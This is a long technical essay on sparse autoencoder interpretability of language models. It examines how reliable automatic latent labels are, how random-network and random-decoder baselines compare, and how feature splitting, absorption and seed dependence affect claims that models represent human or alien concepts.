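All five labels sound reasonable, but the second is useless for prediction, with a score slightly below zero, and the fifth predicts poorly. The label with the highest score lists things with no obvious connection. So a latent may not have the meaning that a plausible label suggests, and it may have several meanings even if its label scores fairly well.

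The advantage of latents shrank in later layers. By layer 4 they scored about the same as the output of independent component analysis, an older method, and in the final layer they scored barely better than the alternatives. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that sparse autoencoders may work less well there, but that the low scores may also come from the labelling method. A late latent is often easiest to describe by what it makes the model write next, and the explainer wasn't given that information. GPT-4 also sometimes missed patterns that depended on the previous or next token.

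A low score can therefore come from a bad latent or a bad label. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, built a tool to help researchers tell the two apart. It gathers labels from three explainers and scores from three methods, treats agreement as a sign of reliability, and has people check selected cases. Three experts used it on 16,384 latents. The tool sorts latents into five categories:

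- well explained;
- missed syntax, where the texts share a surface pattern, such as a word ending, that the labels leave out;
- missed context, where they share a topic or tone that the labels leave out;
- incoherent splitting, where two latents divide one concept arbitrarily;
- noisy activation, where the texts have no coherent pattern.

Missed syntax and missed context are mistakes by the explainer, because a latent in either category has a familiar meaning that is missing from the automatic label.

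### Abstract and multilingual latents

The best-known examples of nameable latents come from Claude 3 Sonnet. One is the Golden Gate Bridge latent, which doesn't depend on the English words. When Templeton and colleagues gave the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in languages including Russian, Korean and Greek, this latent had the highest average activation for each language. It also activated on pictures of the bridge, although the sparse autoencoder was trained only on text.

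Other latents track more abstract properties. One was active on a misspelt variable name in Python and on similar bugs in C and Scheme, but not on typing errors in English prose. It was also active on attempts to divide by zero. Another was active on the name of a function that added numbers, but not when the same name belonged to a function that multiplied them. It was active even on a function that did no arithmetic itself but called one that added numbers.

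A third latent was active on descriptions of people torn between two choices. Templeton and colleagues noticed this latent when they prompted the model to forget a word, which it can't do, and the model was about to output that it had. When they set the latent to twice its normal maximum, the model instead output the word and a statement that it could not really forget. This is better evidence for the latent's name than the matching texts alone, though the latent was again set outside its normal range.

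These examples show that some latents have meanings well beyond single words, but not how common such latents are, because the researchers chose the examples. They say they picked the Golden Gate Bridge latent and three others for close examination because these had straightforward interpretations. For a fairer comparison, they drew 100 latents and 100 neurons at random and had Claude 3 Opus label and score them. The latents did significantly better on average, but doing better than neurons is a weak test if the typical neuron has no recognisable meaning.

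Even good labels fit imperfectly. Strong activity of the Golden Gate Bridge latent nearly always meant the text was about the bridge, but weaker activity also occurred on text about other San Francisco landmarks. Templeton and colleagues found it harder to measure whether a latent is active on *all* the text that fits its label, and they left most of that for later work.

The largest sparse autoencoder in "Scaling Monosemanticity" had 34 million latents, and about 65% of them were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. Those latents gave people no examples to name them from, so the share of all latents that people could name would be at most about a third of the share among active ones.

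### Why a high score can hide a broad label

Most scoring methods test a label on a balanced or nearly balanced set of texts, but the latent may be active on only a tiny fraction of ordinary text. This mismatch makes broad labels look much better than they are.

Suppose that a latent is active only on instructions for baking sourdough, and that an explainer labels it "practical instructions". A scorer then sees 50 excerpts on which the latent is active and 50 on which it is not. Going by the label, it accepts 45 of the active excerpts and wrongly accepts 10 of the inactive ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of active excerpts accepted and the share of inactive ones rejected:

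(45/50 + 40/50) / 2 = (90% + 80%) / 2 = 85%

Now suppose that the latent is active in 100 of every million excerpts. Using the label on a million excerpts, the scorer accepts 90 of those 100 and a fifth of the other 999,900, or 199,980. The latent is active in only 90 of the roughly 200,000 excerpts the scorer accepts, or about one in 2,200.

The label isn't exactly false, since sourdough recipes are practical instructions. It just says almost nothing about when the latent is active.

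A perfect result on the 50 inactive excerpts would not show that most matches are right either. If a better label wrongly matched only 1% of inactive excerpts, there would be a 60% chance of seeing no mistakes in a sample of 50. On the full million, it would still produce about 10,000 false matches alongside the 90 true ones. To show that most matches are right, researchers need either a very large sample of ordinary text or inactive examples chosen to be difficult.

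*From Input to Output* (2026) uses a stricter pass mark. A label must score at least 0.8 both on how much of the latent's activity it covers and on how many boundary cases it rules out. The sourdough label would still pass with random inactive excerpts, scoring 0.9 and 0.8, but it would fail with near misses because "practical instructions" also fits a recipe for ordinary bread.

### Letters, coffee and coffins

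The clearest real example of an imprecise label involves spelling, where anyone can check the right answer. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, looked for latents that represent "starts with this letter" in 36 sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B. With 26 letters, this gave 936 autoencoder-letter pairs. For each pair, they took the latents that were active on at least 70% of the tokens starting with the letter and chose the one active on the fewest tokens overall.

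The latent roughly matched the letter in only 5% of pairs. In 55% it was wider. It typically covered 97% of the tokens that started with the letter, but was active on 2.7 times as many tokens as start with that letter. The latent for B, for instance, was also active on the programming terms "getBean" and "listBox". Choosing latents by overall fit instead of by size did not change the 5% figure.

The extra tokens mostly had the letter near the start, often as the second letter. So "starts with B" is the wrong name, and "has a B near the start" is a better one. The new name is no more alien, though few people would have thought to look for that distinction.

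Even the better name is incomplete. When Zhang and colleagues checked simple descriptions such as "the letter is among the first two" against the whole vocabulary, the descriptions reached F1 scores of only 0.55 to 0.65. F1 is high only if a description covers most of the right tokens and few wrong ones. The scores were low partly because the latents missed many words in languages other than English, such as Indonesian verbs starting with "ber-". The latents missed these words because the model itself encodes their first letter weakly.

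The usual test missed most of this. A language model's rule for the B latent scored 0.93 on unseen tokens but had an F1 of only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. This can happen, as in the sourdough example, because balanced samples barely penalise a description for being too broad.

Ronge and colleagues tried to reproduce Anthropic's results on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They named their paper after a "coffee" latent that was active on coffins. The two words share their first four letters but are unrelated in meaning, so the latent may respond partly to spelling, which would make it a familiar sort of mixture. Ronge and colleagues found latents that they could name and use to steer the model, but they had trouble telling latents on similar themes apart. Two latents might each have a sensible label without anyone being able to say how they differ.

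They also note that automatic labels summarise a list of texts, so they can omit strange behaviour that appears in only a few of those texts. They report that Durmus and colleagues recommend treating automatic labels only as hypotheses about what a latent represents.

### The newest rates

Zhang and colleagues also tested latents that they had not matched to letters. They asked a language model to write a rule for each latent in a random sample of 150, and tested the rules on unseen tokens. The language model produced a rule for 79% of the latents, but only 26% of the latents had a rule with a balanced accuracy of at least 75%.

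This is one of the most recent naming rates for a random sample, but Gemma 2 2B dates from 2024, and there seems to be no comparable figure for a model released in 2025 or 2026. The 26% is also hard to compare with the high ratings of 2023. Zhang and colleagues used single tokens without surrounding text, which made the test too harsh, because a latent for sarcasm or legal argument had no chance of getting a good rule. But the pass mark was generous, since it was lower than the 85% that the sourdough label achieved. The real share of latents with an accurate name could therefore be higher or lower than 26%. The gap between 79% and 26% is more informative, because both figures come from the same latents. It shows that for about half of the sample, a language model offered a rule that then failed.

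For newer models, the evidence is more indirect. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, trained sparse autoencoders with about a million latents each on three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 2025 model from Alibaba. Each layer contains 128 small networks called experts and uses eight of them for each token. Zhuo and colleagues calculated which experts contribute most to each latent, then had GPT-5.5 label up to 2,000 latents per expert in one of the three layers.

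For most experts, the labels clustered around a few themes. One expert's latents were largely about Java and Android programming, another's about web page code, and a third's about geography and weather. GPT-5.5 labelled the latents one at a time, and the grouping by expert came from the calculations of the model being studied, so arbitrary labels would not have clustered by expert in this way. This is good evidence that labels contain real information about a recent model, although a label can identify a latent's general topic and still be far too broad.

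### Scores that change with the sample

A single latent's score may be weak evidence about that latent. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) rescored about 250 latents at a time in Pythia-160M and the 2025 model Apertus-8B, changing one part of the process. They varied the collection of texts, the random draw from it, the explainer and the wording of the label, and compared the effect with that of switching to another kind of sparse autoencoder.

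In every case, scoring choices affected the scores more than the kind of sparse autoencoder did. For simulation scores on Pythia-160M, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variation, and the kind of sparse autoencoder accounted for less than 7%. When a paper reports that a new design gives more nameable latents than an old one, the difference may come from which texts were in the test.

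Van der Ben and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in scores reflected stable differences between latents, on a scale where 1 is perfect and anything under 0.5 is poor. When the texts were redrawn at random, the result for simulation was about zero on both models, and for detection it was 0.18 and 0.07. The ten best latents from one draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as two random lists would. Rewording a label while keeping the texts fixed hardly changed either score. The scores seem to depend on what the labels mean, but each latent is tested on too few texts for a dependable result.

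Averages over many latents were steadier. Across four collections of text, the mean detection score on Pythia-160M stayed between 0.655 and 0.688. A score of 0.67 means that the scorer would rank an active passage above an inactive one about two times in three, compared with one in two by guessing, so the labels helped on average, but not by much. The study measures only whether scores are consistent, and broad labels could still score well consistently.

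The argument that many latents have human names depends on averages and random samples, so this weakens it less than it weakens claims about particular latents, for example that one of them represents deception. Such claims need evidence beyond a high score.

### Do researchers find human concepts because they look for them?

A sceptic can object that interpretability research was bound to find human concepts, because people decide which latents to examine, people or language models trained on human text write the labels, and researchers publish the striking cases. On this view, the process could find human concepts even where there are none.

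Part of this objection fails because nobody tells a sparse autoencoder which concepts to find. Zhuo and colleagues contrast this with earlier studies of experts, which counted how often a model used each expert on text already labeled "code" or "academic". Those studies could only show whether the model's divisions matched categories chosen in advance. Sparse autoencoders found finer divisions that nobody had specified, such as separate experts for geometry and arithmetic.

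Some latents surprised the people who found them. Bricken and colleagues identified three latents for base64 in one small model. Base64 is a way of writing arbitrary computer data as a string of letters and digits. One latent responded mainly to letters, another mainly to digits, and the third had no obvious rule. Eventually the researchers noticed that the third responded strongly to a token that stands for a row of spaces, and worked out that it was active on base64 strings that decode into ordinary text. The distinction between encoded text and other encoded data is familiar, but they had not been looking for it and for a while could not name it.

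Random sampling partly addresses the concern that researchers cherry-picked their examples. Jermyn's ratings and the samples of 100 latents from Claude 3 Sonnet and 150 from Gemma 2 2B all included latents that nobody had chosen for their meaning. Whether nameable latents reflect what a model learned in training is a separate question, and answering it requires a comparison with untrained models.

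Other parts of the objection still hold, because researchers often filter latents before drawing a random sample. *ScopeSAE* (2026), for example, rates 100 latents drawn at random from a pool it calls interpretable, which includes only latents that passed filters on activity and number of contexts. The filters don't test for meaning, but the average rating describes only the latents that passed them.

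Researchers also choose their methods partly by whether the results make sense to them. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion examples partly because more data made the latents seem "sharper". Templeton and colleagues used the training loss as a guide partly because, with suitable settings, a low loss tended to go with latents that people could interpret. So researchers use human concepts when they decide which sparse autoencoders are good enough to publish.

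Searches for particular subjects are even more one-sided. To find out whether Claude 3 Sonnet had latents for subjects such as famous physicists and London boroughs, Templeton and colleagues gave it a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", took the five most active latents and checked whether any of their labels fitted. This is a sensible way to look for a named subject, but it can't find a concept that has no name to put in the phrase.

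Reliance on human concepts is hardest to remove from the judging. A labeller can propose only what it can put into words, and the scorer tests only those proposals. Kim and colleagues classify a latent whose texts show no coherent pattern as "noisy activation", which they count as a fault in the sparse autoencoder. That will usually be right. But if a latent did capture an alien concept, its texts would look incoherent to every person and every labeller, so it would end up in the same category. They use agreement between several labellers as a check, but labellers trained on the same kinds of human text may miss the same things.

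The fact that people can name many latents is therefore good evidence that models represent many familiar things. But we can't infer much about what else models represent from the latents that remain unnamed, because a latent can be hard to name for reasons other than encoding an alien concept. People named the third base64 latent only because they kept studying it after the obvious explanations had failed, and few unnamed latents get that much attention.

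## Whether nameable features come from training

A latent that people can name may reflect a concept the model learned, or only the text the model was given. Text is full of human categories, so a sparse autoencoder might find nameable latents in almost anything computed from text, even if the model has learned nothing.

Before training, a language model's weights are random, and it turns each token into a random vector. It uses the same vector every time that token occurs, so every "papers" adds the same direction to an activation. A sparse autoencoder can reduce its error by giving that direction a latent. One such latent, in an untrained copy of Pythia-6.9B, was active on abrasive papers, a motorist's papers and students' papers. A language model gave it a sensible label, the word "papers" in contexts about written documents, even though the network had not been trained on any text.

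### Networks with random weights

The "papers" latent comes from *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). For that paper, Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on five versions of each of several Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

| Version | Vector for each token | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
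| Untrained | Random, as before training | Random, as before training |
| Partly re-randomised | Learned | Random, with the same mean and variance as the learned weights |
| Fully re-randomised | Random, with the same mean and variance as the learned vectors | Random, with the same mean and variance as the learned weights |
| Noise control | A new random vector at every occurrence | Learned |

The text, the model's architecture and the recipe for the sparse autoencoder stayed the same throughout. Only the noise control broke the link between a token and its vector.

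Heap and colleagues drew 100 latents at random from each sparse autoencoder and had a language model label them. A scorer then used each label to judge whether the right tokens were marked in passages of text. On Pythia-6.9B, scores for the versions with trained and random weights overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. So the scores depended on whether tokens had consistent vectors, and hardly at all on whether the network had been trained.

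The scores of trained and random models overlapped less for the smallest model, whose random versions scored relatively low, and the gap narrowed as models grew. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

Random layers might be expected to scramble the token vectors beyond recognition, but they don't have to. Suppose that an activation x is the sum of a few directions from a large set D, with strengths z:

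x = Dz

If a layer multiplies x by a matrix W of random weights, the result is

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed from D to WD, but the strengths are the same and still mostly zero, so a sparse autoencoder can look for the new directions as it would have for the old ones. Real layers also apply nonlinear functions, which this calculation leaves out. In small simulations, Heap and colleagues found signs that random networks can make their inputs look sparser than they were. They leave open whether this effect matters more than the sparsity already present in the inputs.

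### What random networks lack

Many latents in the random networks were active on a single token regardless of its meaning. One was active on "trainers", whether the word meant coaches, training simulators or running shoes. Another was active on "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark.

Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy. If p is the share of a latent's total activity that falls on each token, its entropy is

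H = −Σ p log₂ p

A latent active on one token has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. The average entropy rose from early to late layers in the trained models, but in the random ones it was generally lower and did not rise this way.

The trained and random models differ most clearly when entropy and label scores are considered together. In random versions of Pythia-6.9B, latents that covered more tokens tended to have worse labels. The trained model also had latents with accurate labels that covered many tokens. The random samples had none, which is good evidence that training produced them. The Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet looks like an extreme case, because an untrained network has nothing to connect a Korean description of the bridge with a photograph of it.

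This answers part of the sceptic's argument, but we don't know how much of it. Entropy is only a rough guide to abstraction, and Heap and colleagues don't estimate what share of a model's latents are both broad and well labelled.

In chess, researchers found that sparse autoencoders recovered much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Language may be an unusually easy case for random networks because rare words often match concepts directly. A chess concept such as a knight fork, in which one knight attacks two pieces at once, need not have such a match.

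Reconstruction quality is an even weaker sign of learning than label scores. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on what each part of Pythia-70M adds to the residual stream. With one exception, the autoencoders explained 80–90% of the variance. Those for the untrained model explained about as much, though the paper gives no separate figure.

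As a benchmark, Solinsky and Pakhomov estimate that their method could explain only about 6% of the variance in pure Gaussian noise. That estimate is too low, since keeping the 32 largest of 512 independent Gaussian numbers captures about a third of the variance. But 80–90% is still well above a third, and repetition in text probably accounts for much of the difference. In Pythia's first layer, for example, the feed-forward part takes only the current token as input, so it gives the same output each time that token occurs, whether or not the model has been trained. A sparse autoencoder could rebuild much of this output by assigning a latent to each common token.

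### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised parts of the sparse autoencoder instead. They built three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** each latent keeps the random direction it started with, and only the encoder learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the encoder learns, and each direction can move, but only up to about 37 degrees from its random start.
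- **Frozen encoder:** the weights that decide how strongly each latent responds to an activation stay random, while the threshold and the decoder learn.

In the main comparison, every version used the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, the same training text and 73,728 latents, with about 160 active per token. The researchers tested whether a label predicts when a latent is active, and whether the single best latent can sort texts by properties such as sentiment or language. They also tested edits, such as swapping latent strengths to make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French.

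In the main comparison, the fully trained version scored very close to the best baseline on each test, with 0.90 against 0.87 for labels, 0.72 against 0.69 for sorting, and 0.72 against 0.73 for editing. However, no single baseline did this well on all three tests.

| Version | Variance explained | Sorting texts | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
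| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Each editing score is the average of how often the target fact changes and how often other facts stay the same, so an intervention that did nothing would score about 0.5. The frozen decoder's 0.55 is therefore only slightly better than doing nothing. In a later layer of the same model, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51, which suggests that none of them could edit much there. Across all the layers and models tested, full training gave a statistically significant advantage in 30 of 30 comparisons for variance, 21 of 30 for sorting and 20 of 30 for editing.

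Only the soft-frozen version matched full training at editing, and its directions are not entirely random, because training can turn each one up to 37 degrees from its random start. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 numbers, so a random direction usually has a cosine similarity of only about 0.02 with any given feature, where 1 would mean they point the same way. A latent that turns 37 degrees towards the feature can raise this to about 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a random start is almost never close enough to a feature for a latent to reach it exactly, but partial alignment may be enough for editing. They also tried a limit of about 18 degrees, which allows a similarity of only about 0.3, and the editing score fell only to 0.68, so their result is still somewhat surprising.

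The label scores are less surprising because a label describes when a latent is active, which the encoder determines, and the encoder was still trained in both baselines with restricted decoders. When the encoder stayed random, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7 on a test where guessing gives 0.5.

All of these comparisons also used a fully trained language model, so a latent with a random direction may still respond to something the model learned. The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that a latent's direction matches one of the model's features, but little reason to doubt that the model learned human concepts. Korznikov and colleagues present the study as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not as a verdict on the method.

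### A test with known features

Nobody knows a language model's true features in advance, so Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They gave four kinds of sparse autoencoder the right number of latents and level of sparsity.

When some features were common and others very rare, as seems true of real models, all four autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, while TopK recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

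When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, so the problem was solvable. BatchTopK limits the number of active latents across a batch of tokens instead of for each token. It recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features, even though it explained about 67% of the variance. TopK's advantage did not carry over to real activations, where its frozen baselines performed nearly as well.

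These artificial features occur independently of each other, unlike features in real text, so we can't use the percentages to estimate how many features a sparse autoencoder misses in Gemma or Claude. But the results show that a sparse autoencoder can reconstruct activations fairly well even when most of its units are wrong. Rare features are especially easy to miss, whether familiar or alien.

### Metrics that detect a random sparse autoencoder

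Some tests do distinguish trained sparse autoencoders from random ones. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) studied two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. They used photographs that people had annotated, including bird pictures with 312 possible attributes, such as a striped breast or a cone-shaped bill. For each attribute, they looked for the latent, or small group of latents, that was active on the pictures annotated with that attribute.

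A latent for "sports ball" might respond to tennis courts instead, because the two often appear together. To check for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in a single attribute. In one pair, a bird's solid breast becomes spotted. The latents for "spotted" should switch on and those for "solid" should switch off, so the score is

average change in "spotted" latents − average change in "solid" latents

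with each change counted as +1, 0 or −1. Perfect latents would score 2, and latents that ignored the edit would score 0.

The score dropped to nearly zero for a sparse autoencoder with random weights and for random activations. The simpler match with annotations also fell clearly. An existing measure of whether a latent responds to similar images hardly changed, and the random sparse autoencoder scored higher than the trained ones on another measure.

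This is a useful reply to the claim that no metric can detect the difference, but the baseline was easy to beat because none of its weights were trained. Korznikov and colleagues trained part of each baseline. Every comparison used trained image models, so the study doesn't test the case Heap and colleagues raised. An untrained language model's "papers" latent could pass a similar test, because it would switch off if someone replaced the word "papers". Annotations also limit the search to concepts people have already listed.

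### What a latent does

Researchers can test whether a model has learned something about papers by studying what a "papers" latent does as well as when it is active. If the model has learned something about papers, the latent should affect its predictions in ways that make sense for papers. The "papers" latent in an untrained network also affects the output, but not in any recognisable pattern.

Solinsky and Pakhomov did this for grammatical number, using sentence openings such as "The dogs that the woman sees", which need a plural verb. One latent in Pythia-70M's first layer was active on plural nouns. When they set its activation to the value it has in the matching singular sentence, the activation of a later latent that helps select plural verbs moved on average 75% of the way to its value in the singular sentence. This also shifted the model towards singular verbs. Because the replacement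 values came from ordinary sentences, this is better evidence than steering a latent at ten times its normal maximum.

Another latent strongly promoted plural verbs when the researchers set its value by hand at the end of such sentences. But without that intervention, it followed the nearer noun ("woman") rather than the subject ("dogs"), so the model wasn't using it to make the verb agree with the subject.

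Conversely, a latent can track a property without affecting the output. Solinsky and Pakhomov found that more latents marked plural nouns than affected the verb. In a 2025 study of formal languages (artificial languages with exact rules), Menon and colleagues found that latents could track interpretable properties of the input while having little causal effect on the model. Researchers know which properties matter in such languages, so a poor label is a less likely explanation for the result.

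Another approach uses the model's weights instead of example texts. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) multiplied each latent's direction by the matrix that turns final activations into scores for the next token. This gives the tokens that the latent directly makes more likely. For one latent in Gemma 2 9B, the top ten included "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "frozen". A latent passed their test if its top tokens had similar spellings and similar vectors in the model, and if its effect was concentrated on a few tokens.

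About a quarter of latents in two Gemma 2 models passed the test. That share depends on cut-offs the researchers set using the median of one layer, so it isn't an estimate of how many latents have a meaning. The test also favours latents that respond to different forms of one word over those that respond to broad subjects.

Liu and Deng then removed latents that had passed the test and measured the change in the score of the token each was supposed to promote. For comparison, they removed a latent of similar size that was active at the same place but had failed the test. Removing the passing latent changed the score more in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer. This confirms that the weights predict a real effect, though there was no particular reason to expect the comparison latent to affect that token. The paper's main experiments don't include an untrained network, which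 ought to fail the test because its vectors for "ice" and "frozen" are no more alike than those for "ice" and "Tuesday".

Latents that seem to deserve the same name can also have different effects. Anthropic describes two latents from a relative of the sparse autoencoder that are both active on the word "green" and promote tokens about green. When researchers asked the model the colour of grass, suppressing the first latent changed the answer to "red", while suppressing the second changed nothing. The second latent fed into later latents for the numerical colour codes used in web pages. When researchers asked for the code for green, suppressing this second latent changed the answer to the code for blue.

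Researchers then asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank similar-looking latents by how likely each was to change an answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.446 when given each latent's example texts and promoted tokens. Its score improved to 0.355 when it was also given the later latents that each one feeds into. The test used only ten groups of latents, so these numbers are rough, but they suggest that the example texts and promoted tokens usually used to name a latent are a weak guide to what it will do on a particular prompt.

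A name is therefore good evidence that a model has learned a concept only if it predicts what the latent does. The name should predict when the latent activates on new texts, including near misses, and should cover more than a token or two unless the latent's effects also fit the concept. Changing the latent's activation within its normal range should change the output as the name implies, and more than a matched control does. An untrained network put through the same steps should fail these tests. Some latents, including the one for plural nouns, do well on several of the tests, but nobody has applied all of them to a large random sample of latents.

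### Latents nobody can name

The same doubts apply to latents that nobody can name. In Heap and colleagues' noise control, latents were active on a wide range of tokens, and their labels scored little better than chance. These latents could hardly represent any concept, human or alien, because the tokens had no consistent vectors. The random networks, which had learned nothing, also produced latents with scattered activity and poor labels.

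In the artificial test, a sparse autoencoder that recovers 3 of 3,200 features must use most of its other latents for mixtures or fragments of features. Many of these latents could be hard to name even if all the underlying features were familiar.

Other latents may look meaningless from their example texts yet have a function that people can state simply. Liu and Deng found latents that influence which earlier tokens the next layer draws information from. Removing one of these changed the expected part of that process more than removing a matched latent did in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer and the kind of latent.

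The tests that Pierucci and colleagues propose for a candidate alien concept therefore also need to check that the latent has no counterpart in a random network. They suggest checking whether independent methods recover it, which matters here too because the latents found depend partly on the sparse autoencoder's size and random starting point.

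## Feature splitting, absorption and leftover polysemanticity

If the latents depend on a sparse autoencoder's size and random starting point, a strange latent may reflect the autoencoder more than the language model. Claiming that a model has alien units assumes that it has units and that the method can find them. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique (there is only one such set), complete (it leaves no feature out) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). Sparse autoencoders seem to meet none of these conditions.

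### One latent becomes several

When researchers train a larger sparse autoencoder on the same activations, several narrower latents often replace a single broad one. This is called feature splitting.

Suppose that a model marks all mathematical text with 3 units along a direction m. It then adds 1 unit along a direction for the branch of mathematics, which is a for algebra, g for geometry and c for calculus. All four directions are at right angles, and the three branches are equally common. The activations are

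algebra: 3m + a
geometry: 3m + g
calculus: 3m + c

and each has a squared length of 10. A small sparse autoencoder with only one latent to spare for mathematics does best by rebuilding the average of the three. That misses two thirds of a unit of squared length on every token, or about 7%. People would name this latent "mathematics".

A larger sparse autoencoder can have three latents, one along each of the three activations. It then reconstructs every token perfectly with a single active latent, but it no longer has a latent for mathematics in general. It could instead keep a latent for m and add one for each branch, which would match how this imaginary model stores the information. But that solution needs two active latents per token, so the sparsity penalty favours the split.

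Because the three new latents share the large m component, the cosine similarity between any two of them is 0.9. Splitting therefore tends to produce clusters of nearly parallel latents. The three base64 latents described earlier came from one latent in a smaller sparse autoencoder. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a pair of latents in Gemma 2 2B, one active on tokens starting with a capital L and the other on tokens starting with a lowercase l.

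These splits are harmless because people can name the pieces, but they make the number of concepts a model seems to have depend on a setting the researcher chooses. A very large sparse autoencoder might split algebra further by some accidental property, such as whether the formula came from a textbook or a forum. The resulting latent would look oddly specific even though the model represents algebra, textbooks and forums only as separate concepts.

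### Why "starts with S" leaves out "short"

Feature absorption is more misleading, because a latent with an obvious name doesn't activate on some of the cases the name covers. Chanin and colleagues studied it using the first letters of words. Suppose a model has two perpendicular directions, s for "starts with S" and t for the word "short".

1. On "sun", the model adds 1 unit of s. On "short", it adds 1 unit of s and 1 unit of t, because the word "short" always starts with S.
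2. A sparse autoencoder could learn one latent along s and another along t. Both would be active on "short", and the reconstruction would be perfect.
3. It could instead point the "short" latent along s + t. That latent would then rebuild "short" alone, and the "starts with S" latent could stay silent.
4. Neither solution has any reconstruction error. On "short", the first costs 2λ in sparsity penalty and the second costs λ, so training favours the second.

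The older penalty on total strength also favors the absorbed solution. With directions of length 1, the strengths on "short" add up to 2 in the natural solution and √2, about 1.4, in the absorbed one.

The general latent now means "starts with S, except for the word 'short'". If other words absorb the letter too, the latent gains more exceptions, and the reasons for them aren't clear from the list of exceptions alone.

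Chanin and colleagues confirmed the mechanism with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, a sparse autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. When one occurred only alongside another, the autoencoder absorbed the general feature into the specific one without affecting the other two. They also proved that absorption lowers the loss in this setting. By that argument, absorption should affect any pair in which one feature implies another, such as "dog" and "animal", although the detailed evidence from real models is about spelling.

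In one sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, a latent looks like a detector for words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It does not activate on "short", though the model can spell the word, but a latent for variants of "short" does. This second latent's direction contains about a fifth as much of the S direction as the first's, but it activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes roughly the same amount of the S direction.

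Chanin and colleagues then asked the model for the first letter of "short" and removed latents one at a time. Removing the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for S far more than removing any other. When they first took the S component out of that latent's direction, removing what remained of the latent had no significant effect. So the model's knowledge of the letter passed through a latent that anyone would have labelled "the word 'short'".

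They found absorption in every language-model sparse autoencoder they tested, including hundreds released by other researchers. Changing the size or sparsity didn't eliminate it. When few latents were active per token, letter latents tended to miss words they should cover, and when many were active, they tended to activate on words they shouldn't. The second error was the main one in the letter study described earlier.

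The S latent does not activate on "short", but a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on activations with known answers) finds the S direction there too. The gap comes from the sparse autoencoder, since the model represents an ordinary letter. Someone who saw only the list of words that activate the latent might wrongly conclude that the model divides up the alphabet in an inhuman way.

### Larger dictionaries and compound latents

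Leask and colleagues inserted latents from larger sparse autoencoders into smaller ones to find out what the larger ones add. They used eight sparse autoencoders for one layer of GPT-2 Small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2 2B. If adding a latent to the smaller autoencoder reduces the reconstruction error, the latent carries information that the smaller one lacked. If the error grows, the latent is another version of information the smaller autoencoder already had, which is now counted twice in the reconstruction.

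Both kinds appeared in the GPT-2 comparison. Latents whose cosine similarity to everything in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 tended to reduce the error when added, while more similar ones tended to increase it. So a small sparse autoencoder misses some features entirely, and the absence of a latent is poor evidence that the model lacks the feature. The missed features can be ordinary, such as the individual chemical elements that a larger sparse autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet represented and a smaller one did not.

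Some latents in the larger dictionaries each resembled several latents in the smaller one. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A sparse autoencoder with six latents could learn one for each colour and shape, so that "blue" and "square" are both active on a blue square. One with nine latents could learn one for each combination, so that only "blue square" is active. The second is sparser, but the network still represents only six concepts.

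They then trained a second sparse autoencoder on the latent directions of the first to break such compounds into parts. A latent for Einstein broke down into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The parts can often be named, which suggests that many narrow latents are combinations of familiar ideas.

This is weaker evidence about the model itself. Similar things often have similar directions, so the Einstein direction could overlap with "scientist" even if the model treats Einstein as a single item. The three parts named above would also fit Max Planck, so whatever distinguishes the two physicists must lie in other parts or in a remainder. The second sparse autoencoder also has a sparsity penalty, which favors the same splitting and combining. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task.

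### The same recipe with another random seed

Even sparse autoencoders of the same size can learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) changed only the seed, the random number that determines a sparse autoencoder's starting weights. When they trained sparse autoencoders with about 131,000 latents on a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the latents recurred across seeds. TopK sparse autoencoders depended on the seed more than the older ReLU kind did.

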